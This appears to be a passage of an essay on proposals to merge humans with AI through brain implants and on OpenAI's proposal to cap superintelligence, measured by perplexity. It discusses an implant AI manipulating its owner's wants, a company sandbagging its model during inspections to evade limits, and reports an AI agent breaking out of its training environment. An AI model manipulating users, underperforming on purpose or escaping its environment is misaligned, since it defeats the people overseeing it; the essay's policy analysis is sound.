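The best-known argument for merging is Elon Musk's. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them go along for the ride. Like Sutskever, he was asking what people would do if AI turned out friendly. But people with a faster link might keep up with AI and still have no say in where it was going.

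Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more worried about conflict. In his essay *The Merge* (2017), he argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, people would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one.)

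Altman's idea of a merge ranges from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. Someone could be well into this kind of merge and still have very little say in anything. Sutskever would presumably not count it as merging, since even a chatbot that is a close friend can only tell a person what it has been doing.

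Hudson's *We're not in the merge* (2017) replied that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them. Sutskever avoids this problem by starting from AI that already cares for sentient life. But this starting point also removes much of Altman's reason for merging, because AI that cares for people has less cause to fight them.

Altman now has his own company in the field, Merge Labs, which competes with Neuralink. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* cites a Financial Times report from August 2025 that put the company's value at $850 million before it had fully launched. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, says that OpenAI's lead investment in the company in January 2026 turned Altman's prediction into a pitch to investors. He does stand to gain if people decide they need implants to keep up with AI, but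 he made the argument eight years earlier, so the company probably isn't why he believes it.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who joined Subsense in 2026, wants a bigger mind for its own sake. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much abstract thinking, to extra computing power in the cloud. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in human ancestors, which made language and art possible. Sutskever sounded much like Kurzweil in 2023, but not in 2025. Kurzweil could be pleased with a device that made people ten times cleverer but gave them no information about what their AI agents were doing. Such a device would do little for the person in Sutskever's example, except perhaps help them ask the agent better questions.

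*Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives a reason closer to Sutskever's. It says it is hard to imagine people keeping "our collective grasp on the world" without several new technologies besides AGI, and predicts that one of them will be a faster fusion of people and machines. However, humanity could keep a collective grasp on events if a few thousand merged people understood them and explained them to everyone else. Sutskever's concern is the individual who only reads reports, and most people would still be in that position, with merged people writing the reports instead of AIs.

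### Would it still be the same person?

Sutskever wants people to remain participants, which requires the merged being to be the same person as before the operation. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that it would be. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines the view, popular among supporters of merging, that a person is a pattern, like a computer program, and survives as long as the pattern does.

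If a person is a pattern, enhancement poses a problem because it changes that pattern. Nobody thinks a small change, such as learning chess, ends a person's life. But if no change were large enough to break the pattern, the view couldn't be used to determine who survives, and nobody has a principled way to decide how large is too large. If a person is instead a living brain, gradually moving their thinking into a machine could end their life, even if the result remembered their childhood and said it felt fine.

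Sutskever's implant is less vulnerable to this objection than copying a mind onto a computer, because it would add to the brain and leave the original in place. People also change a great deal between five and fifty without becoming someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters. On his view, people should care whether their memories, intentions and character continue, and these can continue even when the question "Is it still me?" has no clear answer.

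This reply works best for gradual changes that a person can reverse. One test would be to switch off the AI after ten years and see whether the person was recognisably the same, with the same loves and grudges. If so, Schneider's worry would seem less serious, although the AI might have been more like a very good tool than a part of them. If the person could no longer follow their own plans or explain their own opinions, the AI had probably done most of the participating. Hodak's "third hemisphere" would be the hardest case, because it is meant to change where a person begins and ends.

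### Manipulation through the implant

An AI that could write ideas into a person's brain might also be able to change what that person wanted. Altman's essay contains some evidence from a much weaker technology, which could reach him only through a screen he could put down. He wrote that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms behind phones and social media pushed him to do, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to fight it.

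They were also following their makers' instructions. An implant's AI could therefore manipulate the owner without disobeying the company that made it, if that company earned more from owners who behaved in a certain way.

Merging can't replace alignment, and Sutskever didn't suggest that it could. Altman's argument is more open to criticism, because he hoped merging would make people and AI one team. A person and an AI sharing one head could still want different things, and whichever controlled what the other perceived would have a large advantage.

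The best reply is that engineers could restrict what the device writes to the brain. It might send only material that a person can examine, as they would a page or a picture, and avoid the brain circuits involved in motivation and mood. An independent company could record the signals. Owners could also disconnect for a week each year and spend it with people who knew them before the operation.

These precautions would help, but they would also take away some of what Sutskever wanted. To understand a situation fully, a person needs some sense of what matters in it, which is hard to separate from motivation. The record of signals would be far too long for anyone to read, so another AI would have to check it. The owner of a very safe implant might have a better display than the person with the written report, but still see only what the AI selected.

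### People who refuse or cannot pay

If an implant cost $50,000, including surgery, giving one to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. At $1,000 each, the bill would be $8 trillion, which a world made much richer by AI could probably afford. But rich people would get their implants first. They would then have greater influence for several years, during which they would decide whether to pay for everyone else's.

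Money wouldn't help people who refuse because of their religion, a fear of surgery or agreement with Schneider. Sutskever said in 2023 that others might never follow the first adventurous people. That is less harmless than it sounded if people need to merge to remain participants. The choice wouldn't be very free, because anyone who refused would give up their say in events.

Supporters can answer that most people already leave most decisions to others, and that a merged politician with parents, children and neighbours might represent unmerged people better than an AI agent would. This argument is fairly persuasive, as long as unmerged people can still tell when the politician is doing badly and vote them out. But unmerged people would still rely on somebody else to take part for them, which is close to the position Sutskever was trying to get people out of.

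### Replacing humanity

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, objects to where merging leads. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes between our species dying out with no successors and disappearing after something else has replaced it. Some technologists dread the first outcome but look forward to the second, an attitude Torres calls pro-extinctionism and has repeatedly written against.

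Torres could object to much of Altman's essay. Altman wrote that people would be the first species to design their own descendants, and he guessed that they would either merge successfully or fade into a side branch of evolution. He didn't mention the possibility of ordinary human life continuing much as before.

A supporter could reply that people with brain implants would still be human, just as people with pacemakers are. Writing and telephones changed how people live and think without replacing anyone. This reply is strongest if merging is optional and unmerged people can live well. It is weaker as a defense of Sutskever's version, because he presents merging as something people would need to keep their place in the world. If most people came to believe that, they would probably think less of unaided human minds, even if they treated the people who had them kindly.

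### Keeping AI within human understanding

All these objections are to changing people, so another option is to limit the AI instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Sutskever had also wanted to cap the most powerful AI, but he didn't know how.

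Altman and Brockman start from a worry much like Sutskever's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would keep AI at a level people can understand, rather than raise people's understanding to the AI's level as Sutskever would. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Altman said on a podcast a week later that, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this conclusion hard to accept.

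If the limits worked, the person in Sutskever's example could stay as they were, without merging with AI. They would still get reports from an AI agent, but they could question it and understand its answers, or ask a human expert to check. Nobody would need surgery, and people who distrusted implants would lose nothing by refusing them.

Limiting how clever each AI is would mean waiting longer for any discoveries that only a far cleverer AI could make. It also wouldn't limit how many AIs there are, so a hundred agents that anyone could understand might still write far more than their owner could read. And it wouldn't resolve what Kulveit and colleagues worry about most, because it wouldn't make human labour necessary again.

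#### Measuring the limit

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model needs an average of *b* bits to identify each next word, its perplexity is 2 to the power *b*. At five bits a word, the figure used earlier for typing, perplexity is 32, as if the model were choosing among 32 equally likely words each time. A better model that needed only four bits would score 16. Under the limit, no company's model could score below a set perplexity until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

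Setting such a limit "relative to people" is awkward, however. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most work. OpenAI therefore has to connect the score to something else, and Altman and Brockman propose that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Some kinds of progress could also leave perplexity unchanged. For example, a company might get much more out of a model by giving it longer to think or by having many copies work together.

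#### Enforcing it

Companies would gain here if their models did badly on tests, which is the reverse of their usual incentive. A company could make its model predict text slightly worse during an inspection and then claim to be within the limit. Inspectors would need their own test material and direct access to the model. They would also need to know enough about the large computing clusters to notice an undeclared model.

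Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a rule that companies must prove their safeguards before going further would stop a company that couldn't prove them. But unless somebody independent judges the proof, the rule would have almost no effect.

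The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in October 2026 about several proposals for developing AI safely. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a summary of that report, he favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under this proposal, companies could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety conditions once their models reached certain thresholds. He also mentioned merging the leading AI companies, and opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop all the others.

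At the same meeting, Altman said that OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind its competitors while it waited for everyone to agree. The company has slowed down on its own at least once. Constantin reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company might accept that disadvantage for a few weeks, but accepting it for years would be much harder without a guarantee that its rivals were slowing down too.

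OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Huxiu reports that they still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Even if they settle this, limits on AI would have to bind companies and governments that never joined. *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that such limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Someone who fears that kind of government control more than surgery might still prefer implants.

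The two approaches could also work together. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A successful implant, perhaps from Merge Labs, would presumably count as such growth, so regulators might allow AI that only merged people could understand. To protect everyone else, the rules would have to specify which people AI must remain understandable to.
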